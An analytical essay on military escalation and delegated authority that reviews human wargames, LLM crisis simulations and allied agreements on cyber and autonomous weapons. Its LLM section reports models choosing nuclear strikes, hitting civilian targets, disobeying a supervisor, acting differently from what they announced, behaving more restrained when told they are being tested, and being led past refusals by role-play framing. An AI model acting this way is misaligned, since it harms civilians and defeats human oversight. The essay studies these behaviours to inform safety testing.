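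People may also become more willing to escalate as losses accumulate. In RAND's game, the allies sank the submarine after losing only uncrewed ships and aircraft. Lin-Greenberg's players responded to a single shootdown, so his results may not apply to a country that loses its tenth drone in a month.

### Means and effects

Scholars disagree about what makes an attack cross a threshold. On the effects-based view, it depends on the damage, so destroying a power station by hacking counts the same as destroying it with a missile. On the means-based view, people see cyber, conventional and nuclear weapons as different in kind, so moving from one to another matters even if the damage is equal.

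Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested these views in 2019 with a survey experiment on the American public. They described attacks that had the same effects but used different means. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical one. *Responding to Uncertainty*, an article on covert attacks and public opinion, also reports this finding. Kreps and Schneider call the gap between the domains a firebreak. The reason for it is unclear, but it is probably not just that cyberattacks frighten people less, since *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that people react to cyber terrorism and conventional terrorism in psychologically similar ways.

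Most people seem to consider both the means and the effects of an attack. Americans who judge hypothetical strikes give most weight to the number of civilians likely to die. When the expected deaths are equal, they still prefer cyberattacks to conventional strikes, and conventional strikes to chemical or biological ones. Either kind of reasoning could explain Lin-Greenberg's result, because drones and crewed aircraft are different means, and shooting down a crewed aircraft may also kill the crew, which is an effect.

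Allies that hold different views could agree on all the evidence about a drone attack and still disagree about whether it crossed a threshold. If an armed drone exploded in an empty field, almost nothing would have happened on the effects-based view, but on the means-based view a foreign weapon would have exploded on allied territory.

Surveys are probably better evidence of political pressure than of what a cabinet would do. A respondent who supports retaliation loses nothing if it goes wrong and faces no enemy response, which can change the result. Kunertova cites a 2022 wargame experiment by Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum, in which low-yield nuclear weapons replaced larger ones but did not make nuclear use more likely. When Reddie and Goldblum put scenarios from the game to survey respondents, the smaller weapons did seem to make escalation more likely.

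### Experts on a drone attack in the Baltic

The Atlantic Council workshop behind Kunertova's report came closest to the problem NATO faces. Policy experts and scholars met in Washington, under rules that kept their remarks anonymous, and ranked seven possible responses to a hypothetical fast and lethal attack by AI-enabled drones on the Baltic region.

| Response | Experts' view |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic action | Came first, often together with electronic warfare |
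| Electronic warfare | Came first, often together with diplomacy |
| Conventional strike or interception | Second group |
| Cyberattack | Second group |
| Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers | Second group |
| Economic sanctions | Useful in the medium term, not as an immediate response |
| Nuclear weapon designed to produce an electromagnetic pulse | Least probable and most escalatory |

The electromagnetic pulse would disable the drones' electronics. The experts agreed that using such a weapon over NATO territory would be unacceptable, even to stop an attack. They worried that it would break the taboo on nuclear use, set a precedent and encourage more countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

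Kunertova draws partly on this discussion to argue that AI matters less than target, damage and casualties. The expert participants still saw enemy troops close to a border as more escalatory than an AI-enabled swarm. However, they objected to the nuclear pulse mostly because it was nuclear, and would have ranked it as the most escalatory response even if a low-altitude burst killed few people. This suggests that people care far more about whether a weapon is nuclear than about whether it uses AI.

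Kunertova publishes neither the number of participants nor their scores, so readers cannot tell whether participants nearly all agreed on the ranking or were closely divided. She writes that they ranked the responses by how escalatory they seemed, but also calls the top responses the most preferred. The two can differ, because a government may prefer a riskier response if it is more likely to work. All the participants considered an attack that used AI, so their view that AI makes little difference does not come from comparing responses to attacks with and without it.

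More importantly for predelegation, the exercise compared responses, not ways of authorising them. It set no four-minute deadline and did not compare a commander who could act alone with one who had to consult 32 governments. The ranking therefore gives no direct evidence for Kunertova's recommendation to predelegate authority, but it suggests which responses would cause least alarm if a commander had to choose quickly. Jamming ranks near the top, and because its effects can be reversible, jamming by mistake may do less harm than firing a missile by mistake.

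Other expert games have led to practical proposals. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) describes an exercise by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, about a South China Sea crisis six years in the future. The United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both American and Chinese forces had large numbers of uncrewed aircraft and vessels. The participants favoured safety rules for these systems even if China rejected or broke them. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander who convened the game, argued that the United States would lose little because it would probably program its systems to behave that way anyway. Existing rules fit uncrewed systems badly because some, for example, require a lookout on duty at all hours.

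*Grey zone games*, published by Australia's United States Studies Centre, draws a similar lesson about allies from a 2025 simulation with Australia, Japan and the United States. It recommends that the three countries develop rules of engagement and command structures that allow for allies wanting a larger role. Like the Washington workshop, these exercises produced expert advice that may be good, but nobody has tested it against an alternative.

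### When players delegate

In the largest of the wargames, players could choose whether to predelegate. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams. Teams faced two crises, one more intense than the other, between nuclear states of comparable strength. The researchers varied only whether a team's nuclear command system had a weakness that hackers could use, and whether the team had a cyber weapon against the enemy's system.

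The teams with a weakness showed no immediate tendency to use nuclear weapons early, although many theorists had expected this of a government afraid of losing control of its nuclear forces. Some of these teams handed launch authority to lower-level commanders or relied on automation. They seem to have been confident that this solved the problem, and Schneider and colleagues consider that confidence dangerous because it makes accidental nuclear use more likely. They found a greater danger in the teams that had a cyber weapon. Those teams became overconfident and tended to run more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces.

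The players had much the same reason to delegate as the American presidents who feared that an attack would cut off their commanders. The result helps explain why predelegation appeals to leaders, but doesn't show that predelegation works. The higher risk of accidents seems to be inferred from theory, since the main comparison was between teams' decisions under different cyber conditions. The crisis was also nuclear, whereas a drone incident over the Black Sea usually leaves communications intact.

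Uncertainty about the enemy's AI had a different effect in *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research institute. In two exercises in 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played Green State, which had promised to defend a smaller ally, Orange State. Unknown to the players, their nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, followed a script that moved from a territorial dispute to limited missile strikes, which killed four Green State advisers, and then to large attacks that also hit early-warning radars. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One group knew how far Purple State had built AI into its forces, and the other knew that it had AI systems but not what they could do.

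The groups did not differ significantly in their overall approach to the crisis, the force of their first responses or their ratings of the risk of nuclear escalation. In the third round, players who did not know the rival's capabilities chose stronger conventional attacks, arguing that hitting harder would stop the crisis from growing. The other group chose limited strikes, hoping to leave the rival's leaders and algorithms room to de-escalate.

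CSIS concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own", but its study's design cannot establish this. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the study lacks a comparison with a rival without it, which CSIS recommends for future work. The study is also small, with 14 or 15 people in each group. If half the players in one group had chosen a forceful response, about 93% of the other group would have had to choose it for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so their answers were not fully independent.

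For the same reason, the one statistically significant result should be read with caution. CSIS reports about six comparisons. If knowledge of the rival's AI had no effect on any of them and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level. Yet the result is plausible, and it supports Shugart's case for announcing some rules. An enemy who does not know what an automated defence will do may hit it harder, but also learns less about how to defeat it.

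### Machines as delegates

Experiments can also test Schelling's argument about commitment. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) asked British members of Parliament and members of the public about a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons. Respondents who read that an automated system would carry out the threat tended to find it more credible and were more willing to back down.

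This supports part of Schelling's argument, but the survey measured how people reacted to the threat, not whether a government would be willing to build such a system or whether it would work. Respondents also knew that the threat was automated, while the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. A threat to fire at intruding drones is much more modest, and an opponent may believe it even if an officer controls the NATO battery.

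The value of a machine that advises an officer depends partly on whether the officer trusts it too much. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied this in an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft and could receive advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

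If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to AI could make a crew more trusting without making it better at spotting mistakes. The Patriot crews' training had a similar fault. But the respondents were ordinary adults who faced no real missile and didn't have to answer for their decisions. A trained crew would know more about aircraft and have more reason to take care, but it would also have less time. Erskine adds that people who rely on automated advice may gradually stop maintaining the expertise they need to question it, an effect that a single experiment cannot capture.

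### Time and authority

RAND found that speed caused escalation, while CSIS found that AI made little difference to how players managed the early crisis. The two games differed in design. RAND's players had systems that acted at machine speed, whereas CSIS varied what players knew about a rival's AI. The CSIS players also had time for discussion and used it to look for diplomatic openings and ways to slow events down. Some wanted to disrupt the rival's decision-support systems to give people a chance to respond. Kunertova takes a position between the two findings, as she considers AI no more escalatory in itself but expects its speed to make inadvertent escalation more likely.

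The disagreement about speed is hard to settle with these studies because none of them compared people who had little time with people who had more. Their designs also differ widely in other ways.

| Study | Evidence | What differed between groups |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | One game | Nothing |
| Lin-Greenberg | Several games and a survey of officers | Whether the lost aircraft had a crew |
| Kreps and Schneider | Survey of the American public | Means of attack |
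| Schneider and colleagues | 115 teams | Cyber weakness and cyber weapon |
| CSIS | 29 players in two exercises | Knowledge of the rival's AI |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Whether advice came from a person or an AI system |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | British MPs and members of the public | Whether the nuclear threat was automated |
| Kunertova | One workshop | Nothing |

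A survey can reach thousands of people and isolate a cause, but it usually records an opinion about one moment. A wargame lets people bargain, misunderstand each other and suffer the consequences, but even 580 players make only 115 independent decisions in each crisis if they decide in teams. A workshop can consider a problem as specific as drones over the Baltic, but its result depends heavily on who was invited. When different methods produce the same result, their weaknesses are less likely to explain it. The findings are fairly consistent that deaths matter a great deal. RAND's game changed after the first deaths, Lin-Greenberg's teams retaliated only when an aircraft had a crew, and the Washington experts listed casualties among the factors that determine how an attack is perceived.

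Researchers could test predelegation directly by giving one set of air defence teams authority to fire and requiring another to call a minister. Both sets would then be shown a mixture of armed drones and harmless aircraft, with either 4 or 17 minutes of warning. Counting late responses and mistaken shots would give estimates of *q*, *f* and *g*, the quantities in the delegation model that are now guesses. A participant with other things to do would have to play the minister, because a minister who always answered at once would make consultation look better than it is.

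Such an experiment would need many teams. Suppose teams with authority fire on 20% of false alarms and teams that have to ask fire on 5%, as in the model. Researchers would need about 75 teams under each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 150 in all, which is more than Schneider and colleagues recruited. Trained crews probably make fewer mistakes. If the true rates were 2% and 0.5%, researchers would need about 860 teams under each arrangement. Simulators could reduce the number of teams needed, because one crew can face dozens of alarms in a day. However, a crew that expects an alarm every ten minutes is in a different situation from one that has waited months for its first.

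## Simulations in which language models make the decisions

A researcher can put the same crisis to a language model 860 times in an afternoon, whereas recruiting 860 air defence teams would be impractical. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, and users can instruct it to answer as a government or a commander. Before a government lets a model advise an officer or act for one, the government needs to know whether the model will keep to the thresholds in its orders, especially when time is running out. Most of the evidence is about how readily models escalate in games, and little of it is about whether they obey a written limit.

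### The first simulated wars

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) built the game that several later studies draw on, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Elbaum and Panter (2025) rebuilt it and describe how it worked in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. One language model played eight invented nations, each with its own history and aims, for 14 simulated days. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, from peace negotiations to nuclear strikes. A language model then summarised the consequences, and the nations received the summary before their next move. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no crisis.

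Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear strike. These scores depend on a judgement about how bad each act is. A nation that carried out one nuclear strike and thirty peace initiatives scored at −2 would finish with a total of zero.

The five models, all now well out of date, were GPT-4, a base version of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. All of them escalated early, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict the sudden jumps in escalation. The base version of GPT-4 escalated most. It was the only model not trained with human feedback, a method that rewards the kinds of answers people rate highly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory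 ones. Violent or nuclear escalation was rare, but most of the models produced it.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in the same two-move wargame about a US-China crisis. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or only to give the team's decision. The simulated players hardly responded to one another, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background or preferences. A commander who asks a model to imagine what a cautious colleague would say may therefore learn little.

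### Nuclear crises with a last turn

Kenneth Payne of King's College London designed a more detailed game for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

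Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. The figure may be a little too high, because he seems to count every option from limited nuclear use upwards, including two that are threats to attack cities. The models differed in how far they escalated.

| Model | Games in which it crossed the line for tactical use | Games with a strategic threat | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
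|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents, after choosing a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Each nuclear-level step carried a 5% to 15% risk that the game would replace it with an option one to three rungs higher on the escalation ladder, and the opponent could not tell that this was a mistake. At a 10% risk per step, a player who takes seven such steps has a 52% chance of at least one accident, so stopping just below a threshold gives little protection.

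Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. Half of these ended well before the deadline because one side had already gained enough territory to win outright. GPT-5.2 crossed the line for tactical use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Claude's median peak escalation was a threat to destroy cities in both kinds of game.

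In one of the games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns and then chose several tactical nuclear strikes on the 19th. An 18-turn safety test would have suggested that the model was restrained.

### What the deadline measured

Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of each scenario. The open-ended games were about alliance credibility and rising powers. In one of the deadline scenarios, players read that an enemy nuclear strike was coming and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, they read that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". A model that used nuclear weapons in these games may have been following the briefing rather than reacting to the deadline.

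The cleanest comparison is probably a race for mineral deposits, because its scenario text did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 escalated to at least limited nuclear use in both of its games in that scenario, but only once in the open-ended games. This suggests that the deadline had some effect, although the sample is only two games and the race's winner-takes-all stakes could also explain the escalation.

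These deadlines also limited the number of moves, not the time the models had to think. A minister with a cruise missile approaching runs out of time. The two situations are alike only at the very end, when doing nothing means certain loss. An air defence battery faces this just before its decision window closes.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models only the last move of a game and varied who was ahead. The model's side had nuclear weapons and the opponent had none, so launching always guaranteed victory. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when it would otherwise lose, and in none when the sides were level or it was winning. Since every run was at the last move, this difference came from the prospect of defeat rather than the deadline. But the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 launched more often when the sides were level than when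 it was losing, and five other models launched in most runs regardless of the position.

If models like Opus advised air defenders, orders that described holding fire as a catastrophe could be riskier than orders that only set a short time limit. No published experiment seems to have tested this by giving a model 4 minutes of warning in some runs and 17 in others, with everything else the same, although doing so would cost very little.

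### Keeping to a limit

These games generally did not give the models an agreed threshold, so they offer little direct evidence of whether a model would keep to one. Payne's comparison of what models announced with what they did is indirect evidence. When Claude chose actions low on the escalation ladder, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle of the ladder, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. This suggests that a model's statement of what it will do is a poor safeguard, but it does not show that Claude would disobey an order, because the game allowed deception and rewarded winning.

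Fujimoto and Benz cite more direct evidence from Xu and colleagues (2025), who tested 12 models in simulated settings. The results included nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not eliminate the problem. Fujimoto and Benz do not give a rate, so their summary shows that disobedience is possible but not how common it is.

The laws of war also limit what a commander may do, whatever the objective. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether models complied with the principle of distinction, which allows attacks on military objectives but not on civilians or civilian property. He ran 90 crisis simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation,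 and Gemini averaged 0.90.

Drinkall also scored the models' tolerance for civilian harm. The average score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, possibly because the crisis became more violent. Whatever the cause, a commander who had checked only the first few recommendations would have underestimated the later harm. Drinkall used publicly available models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

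### Instructions that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter tried to make a model less escalatory without retraining it. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They changed its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words, or added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. They ran ten simulations of each version.

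| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Instruction to balance aims against unwanted enemy reactions | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 57% |

Telling the model to think about de-escalation worked much better than telling it what researchers know about escalation, but the nations still escalated to some extent under every version. On the last day, the average escalation score was 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction and 11.1 without it.

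The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, which had averaged 0.08 per nation per game. That is encouraging, but if none of ten games includes a nuclear strike, the true chance of one could still be as high as 26% per game at the usual 95% confidence limit.

A lower escalation score is not necessarily a better result. Elbaum and Panter point out that their game did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A model that never fired would have a very low escalation score, but it would let every armed drone through. In the delegation model, the instruction might reduce mistaken responses but increase unanswered attacks, and a government would have to measure both. A low temperature also makes copies of a model answer more alike, so forty air-defence batteries using the same model would be more likely to make the same mistake together.

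### Why the results differ so much

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use than Payne did. They work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that supplies planning software to the US military. They collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. On questions about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models threatened nuclear force more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

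GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 nuclear studies described so far, so its results show how much depends on the test.

| Study | Task | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A game of up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | A game with a limit of 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | The last move of a game that a launch always wins | 100% of answers |
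| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five options | Under 2% of answers |

Part of the gap arises because one study's rate is per game and another's is per answer. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made roughly 31 decisions between them per game. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one nuclear strike.

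The rules probably explain much of the rest. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further gained territory. Threats to destroy cities had little effect on territory until a player had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, and a player trying to win under these rules had little reason to. No people played the game, so it is unclear whether they would have been more restrained. Jensen and colleagues gave models a list of options, with no territory to gain and no way to win.

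Role-play also affects the results. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so the experiment presented the decision as a move in an academic game. This made the test possible but bypassed the refusals, which might have been the models' most useful safeguard. Bad decisions in these games also cause no real deaths.

Small changes of wording can have large effects. Touchent ran the same scenarios in four languages, including English and French, the official languages of NATO. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in French. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite, launching in 53% of runs in English and 100% in French. Two allied headquarters could therefore ask the same model the same question in different languages and get different advice. Differences in translation do not fully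 explain such effects. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese instead of English, launches fell from 93% to 37%.

Models' choices also vary with the country they advise. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The gap may partly reflect the countries' real policies. In an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others, which covered escalation more broadly, models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain, according to Elbaum and Panter.

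The models also gave inconsistent answers when only the order of the options changed. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and the models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

### Models that know they are being tested

Most of these studies used models that developers have since replaced. The most recent study, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) by Maxim Chupilkin of the University of Oxford, surveys 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Chupilkin asked each model to imagine leading a country and rate its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios differed in the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost.

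In half of the runs, Chupilkin added a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 once it was added. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, rather than because they all gave more weight to civilian deaths.

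A model that recognises a safety test may look more restrained than it will be in use. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average rating fell from 26.8 to almost zero when Chupilkin told it that it was being tested. The same model launched in all of Touchent's English runs in which it was losing or level. A procurement official who saw only the first result might have considered the model very safe.

In Chupilkin's experiment, the models only gave ratings, so it does not show what the newer models would do over several days of crisis. They also had no deadline. No wargame with models released since mid-2026 appears to be public.

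### When one rare action matters most

A model's average behaviour can hide how often it chooses the action that a government most needs to prevent. Of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to choose no escalation (58% of its answers) but also the most likely to use nuclear weapons (1.9%). It also gave the most consistent answers, so neither low average escalation nor consistency shows that a model is safe.

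A government would need about 30,000 test decisions without a failure to be 95% confident that a model crosses a threshold less than once in 10,000 decisions. Payne's 21 games contained about 660. Even 30,000 successes would be weak evidence if the test questions differed from the real ones, or if the model behaved better because it detected that it was being tested.

A government can avoid relying on such estimates for the worst actions by making it impossible for the model to take them. If a drone battery's software has no connection to the missiles that could strike a launch site, the model's recommendation to strike it cannot start a war by itself. An officer may still act on that recommendation, so the safeguard protects more against a machine acting alone than against bad advice.

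### Whether the games resemble command

Critics can reasonably object that these games measure the text a model produces, not decisions in a chain of command. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their single questions are not meant to resemble real use, and that their lists of options leave out consulting allies, signalling privately and asking for more information. That omission matters for predelegation because an officer's main advantage over a fixed program is being able to hold fire and ask. In a small follow-up, they let models reject every listed option. The models did so in 19% of the escalation answers, and across all topics the alternatives they proposed usually combined the original options or attached conditions to them.

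Elbaum and Panter think calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They attribute the alarming results to researchers using models casually, without the careful instructions a professional would add. Their own experiment partly supports this, but it tested only one small model in one scenario.

Armed forces are already adopting these models, which is the reply to the critics. Drinkall lists American programmes up to July 2025, including Thunderforge, which the Pentagon awarded to Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. Thunderforge is meant to draft plans and test courses of action, first for the US Indo-Pacific and European commands. The head of the European command is traditionally also NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR). Maven reportedly included Claude during the Iran war, and NATO has pledged to adopt AI models too.

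The critics are right that nobody should treat Payne's 95% as the probability that a real adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. But their objection applies less to a planning model than to a weapon, because a planning model produces text. The models' sensitivity to language, wording and signs of a test is also more likely to carry over to real use than any particular escalation rate. Military versions have their own instructions, documents and tools, which could make them better or worse, so armed forces would have to test the complete system.

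A commander who uses a planning model still makes the decision, but the model influences which options he considers. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal. Staff with a day to plan can question the model's options and add missing ones, but an officer who has one minute, as the Patriot crew in Kuwait did, would probably have to choose from the options on the screen.

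## What allies have already agreed in writing

Governments can decide in advance what an officer with one minute to act may do, but they have to write it down. To be usable, the order must specify an observable event, a permitted response and who may choose that response. Allies have signed many texts about fast attacks and military AI, and most leave out at least one of these. A plan that the United States and South Korea signed in 2013 seems to come closest to including all three, though much of it is secret.

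### Korea after Yeonpyeong

On 23 November 2010 North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island near the disputed sea border, and killed two marines and two civilians. By the usual counts it fired about 170 shells and the South Korean marines fired 80 back. Many South Koreans thought this response was too weak. The next defence minister, Kim Kwan-jin, told troops to shoot first and report afterwards rather than ask whether to shoot.

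Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, wrote in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that South Korea's first plans for retaliation were disproportionately aggressive and involved aircraft as well as artillery. American leaders spent days on the phone trying to contain the crisis. They had a direct stake because South Korea commands its own forces in peacetime, but an American general would command both countries' forces in a war. A South Korean officer's response to a local attack could therefore start a war that the American general would have to run.

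The South Korean and US militaries signed the Combined Counter-Provocation Plan on 22 March 2013. An official American release, DVIDS's *Officials Sign Plan to Counter North Korean Threats* (2013), says that South Korea leads under the plan with US support, and that the plan includes procedures for consultation and action. DW's *New US, South Korea pact* (2013) reported that earlier agreements had provided for American help only in a full-scale war. According to the American broadcaster VOA, the plan lets South Korea request US support in smaller clashes and left wartime command unchanged.

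The plan names who leads, but the public does not know what would trigger it. Stars and Stripes' *US, South Korea agree on response plan if North Korea attacks* noted that the American statement did not define "provocation". It is also unclear whether consultation gives Washington a veto or only advance warning.

South Korea described its planned response more openly. It threatened to attack the source of a provocation and also "its supporting forces and its commanding post", according to a newspaper report copied by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles. In the model of two sides that answer each other's attacks, the South's reply at Yeonpyeong was about 0.47 times the North's attack. If a new policy raised that multiple to 3, an exchange would die out only if the North answered each Southern attack with less than a third of that attack's force. Counting shells also understates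 the change, because a single missile that hits a command post may cross a threshold that 80 shells aimed at artillery did not.

A small incident in May 2020 shows how such orders can work in practice. North Korean machine-gun fire hit a South Korean guard post, and the South fired back 32 minutes later. The American-led United Nations Command, which oversees the armistice, found that both sides had broken it, but it could not determine whether the North had fired on purpose. South Korea may have retaliated for an accident. The exchange stopped there, but that is weak evidence of what would follow a strike on a command post.

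### When a cyberattack counts as an armed attack

At the Wales summit in September 2014, NATO leaders declared that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, and that the North Atlantic Council would decide case by case. In Brussels in June 2021, they added that several significant cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. Without this addition, an attacker could have done serious damage over a year by keeping each intrusion just below the threshold.

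The allies did not publish a method for adding attacks together. They would have to agree on which incidents count, over what period, and whether the same state was behind them. Suppose investigators are 80% sure that a particular state carried out each of ten intrusions. If their errors are independent, the chance that it carried out all ten is about 11%. Evidence linking the intrusions, such as shared servers, would raise that figure, but collecting it takes time.

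Allies leave the threshold vague so that an attacker cannot safely stop just short of it. But an officer cannot use a vague threshold as a response trigger, and even a victim may be unsure whether an attack has crossed it. After a cyberattack on Albanian government systems in 2022, which Albania and its allies blamed on Iran, Prime Minister Edi Rama considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran instead.

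National governments also keep control of the cyber tools they would use to respond to an attack. Since 2018, allies have had an arrangement for lending NATO what they call sovereign cyber effects. A NATO commander can ask for a result, such as the loss of an enemy radar network, and a willing country produces it with its own people and software. The country need not show its allies how the tool works, which protects secrets that would be useless once exposed. The North Atlantic Council cannot predelegate such an operation to SACEUR on its own, because the lending country must also consent in advance. If the Council and that country each had an independent 30% chance of answering in time, both would do so only 9% of the time.

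The United States has delegated more authority within its own government. President Obama's 2012 policy required a lengthy review by several departments for many cyber operations. In August 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which is classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said in 2020 that the memorandum allows the president to delegate well-defined authorities to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. Under a law also passed in August 2018, if national leaders determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing" cyber campaign against the United States, they may authorise Cyber Command to disrupt it with proportional action abroad.

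This law is unusually specific for a public text, naming the possible attackers, the kind of response and the command that would carry it out. It still requires a judgement that a campaign is continuing, which no sensor can make in seconds. The 2018 changes mainly removed meetings between departments, which could take weeks, and gave the authority to a cabinet member rather than an officer at a console. According to press reports in 2022, the Biden administration reviewed the memorandum and left the Pentagon with most of its powers, but the details of that review remain secret.

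Delegating authority over cyber operations can also affect allies that had no part in the decision. In 2016 Cyber Command attacked Islamic State propaganda on servers in several countries, reportedly including Germany, after American officials argued about whether to notify those governments. If a commander can act before departments have time to meet, allies may have no chance to object.

### How governments supervise weapons and software

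The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version of Directive 3000.09 in force since January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording does not require a person to approve each shot. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official nonetheless claims that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive.

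Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need, Breaking Defense reported. Some defensive weapons that act under human supervision are exempt, including those defending crewed bases and ships against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle one at a time. A battery facing 200 drones may therefore be exempt, even though its crew would have the least time to notice a mistake.

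Under the directive, a weapon must also stop or ask an operator if it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. The original 2012 version barred some uncrewed systems from choosing new targets if they lost contact. American nuclear orders in the 1950s instead gave officers more authority when communications failed. The difference probably makes sense, because an officer who cannot reach the capital can still judge the situation, while a drone that loses contact may lose its only human supervisor. But restricting the drone also lets an enemy stop it by jamming the link.

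None of this specifies when a crew should fire. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's announcement of the 2023 version, states that operators must follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. The 2012 definition of an "unintended engagement", which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, also refers to rules of engagement and the commander's intent. A battery can therefore pass every review and still fire too early if someone else has written poor rules of engagement.

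Allies cannot easily check how the directive works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon repeatedly refused to say which weapons had gone through the directive's review. An allied commander whose aircraft fly past an American battery may not know whether anyone reviewed its automatic mode.

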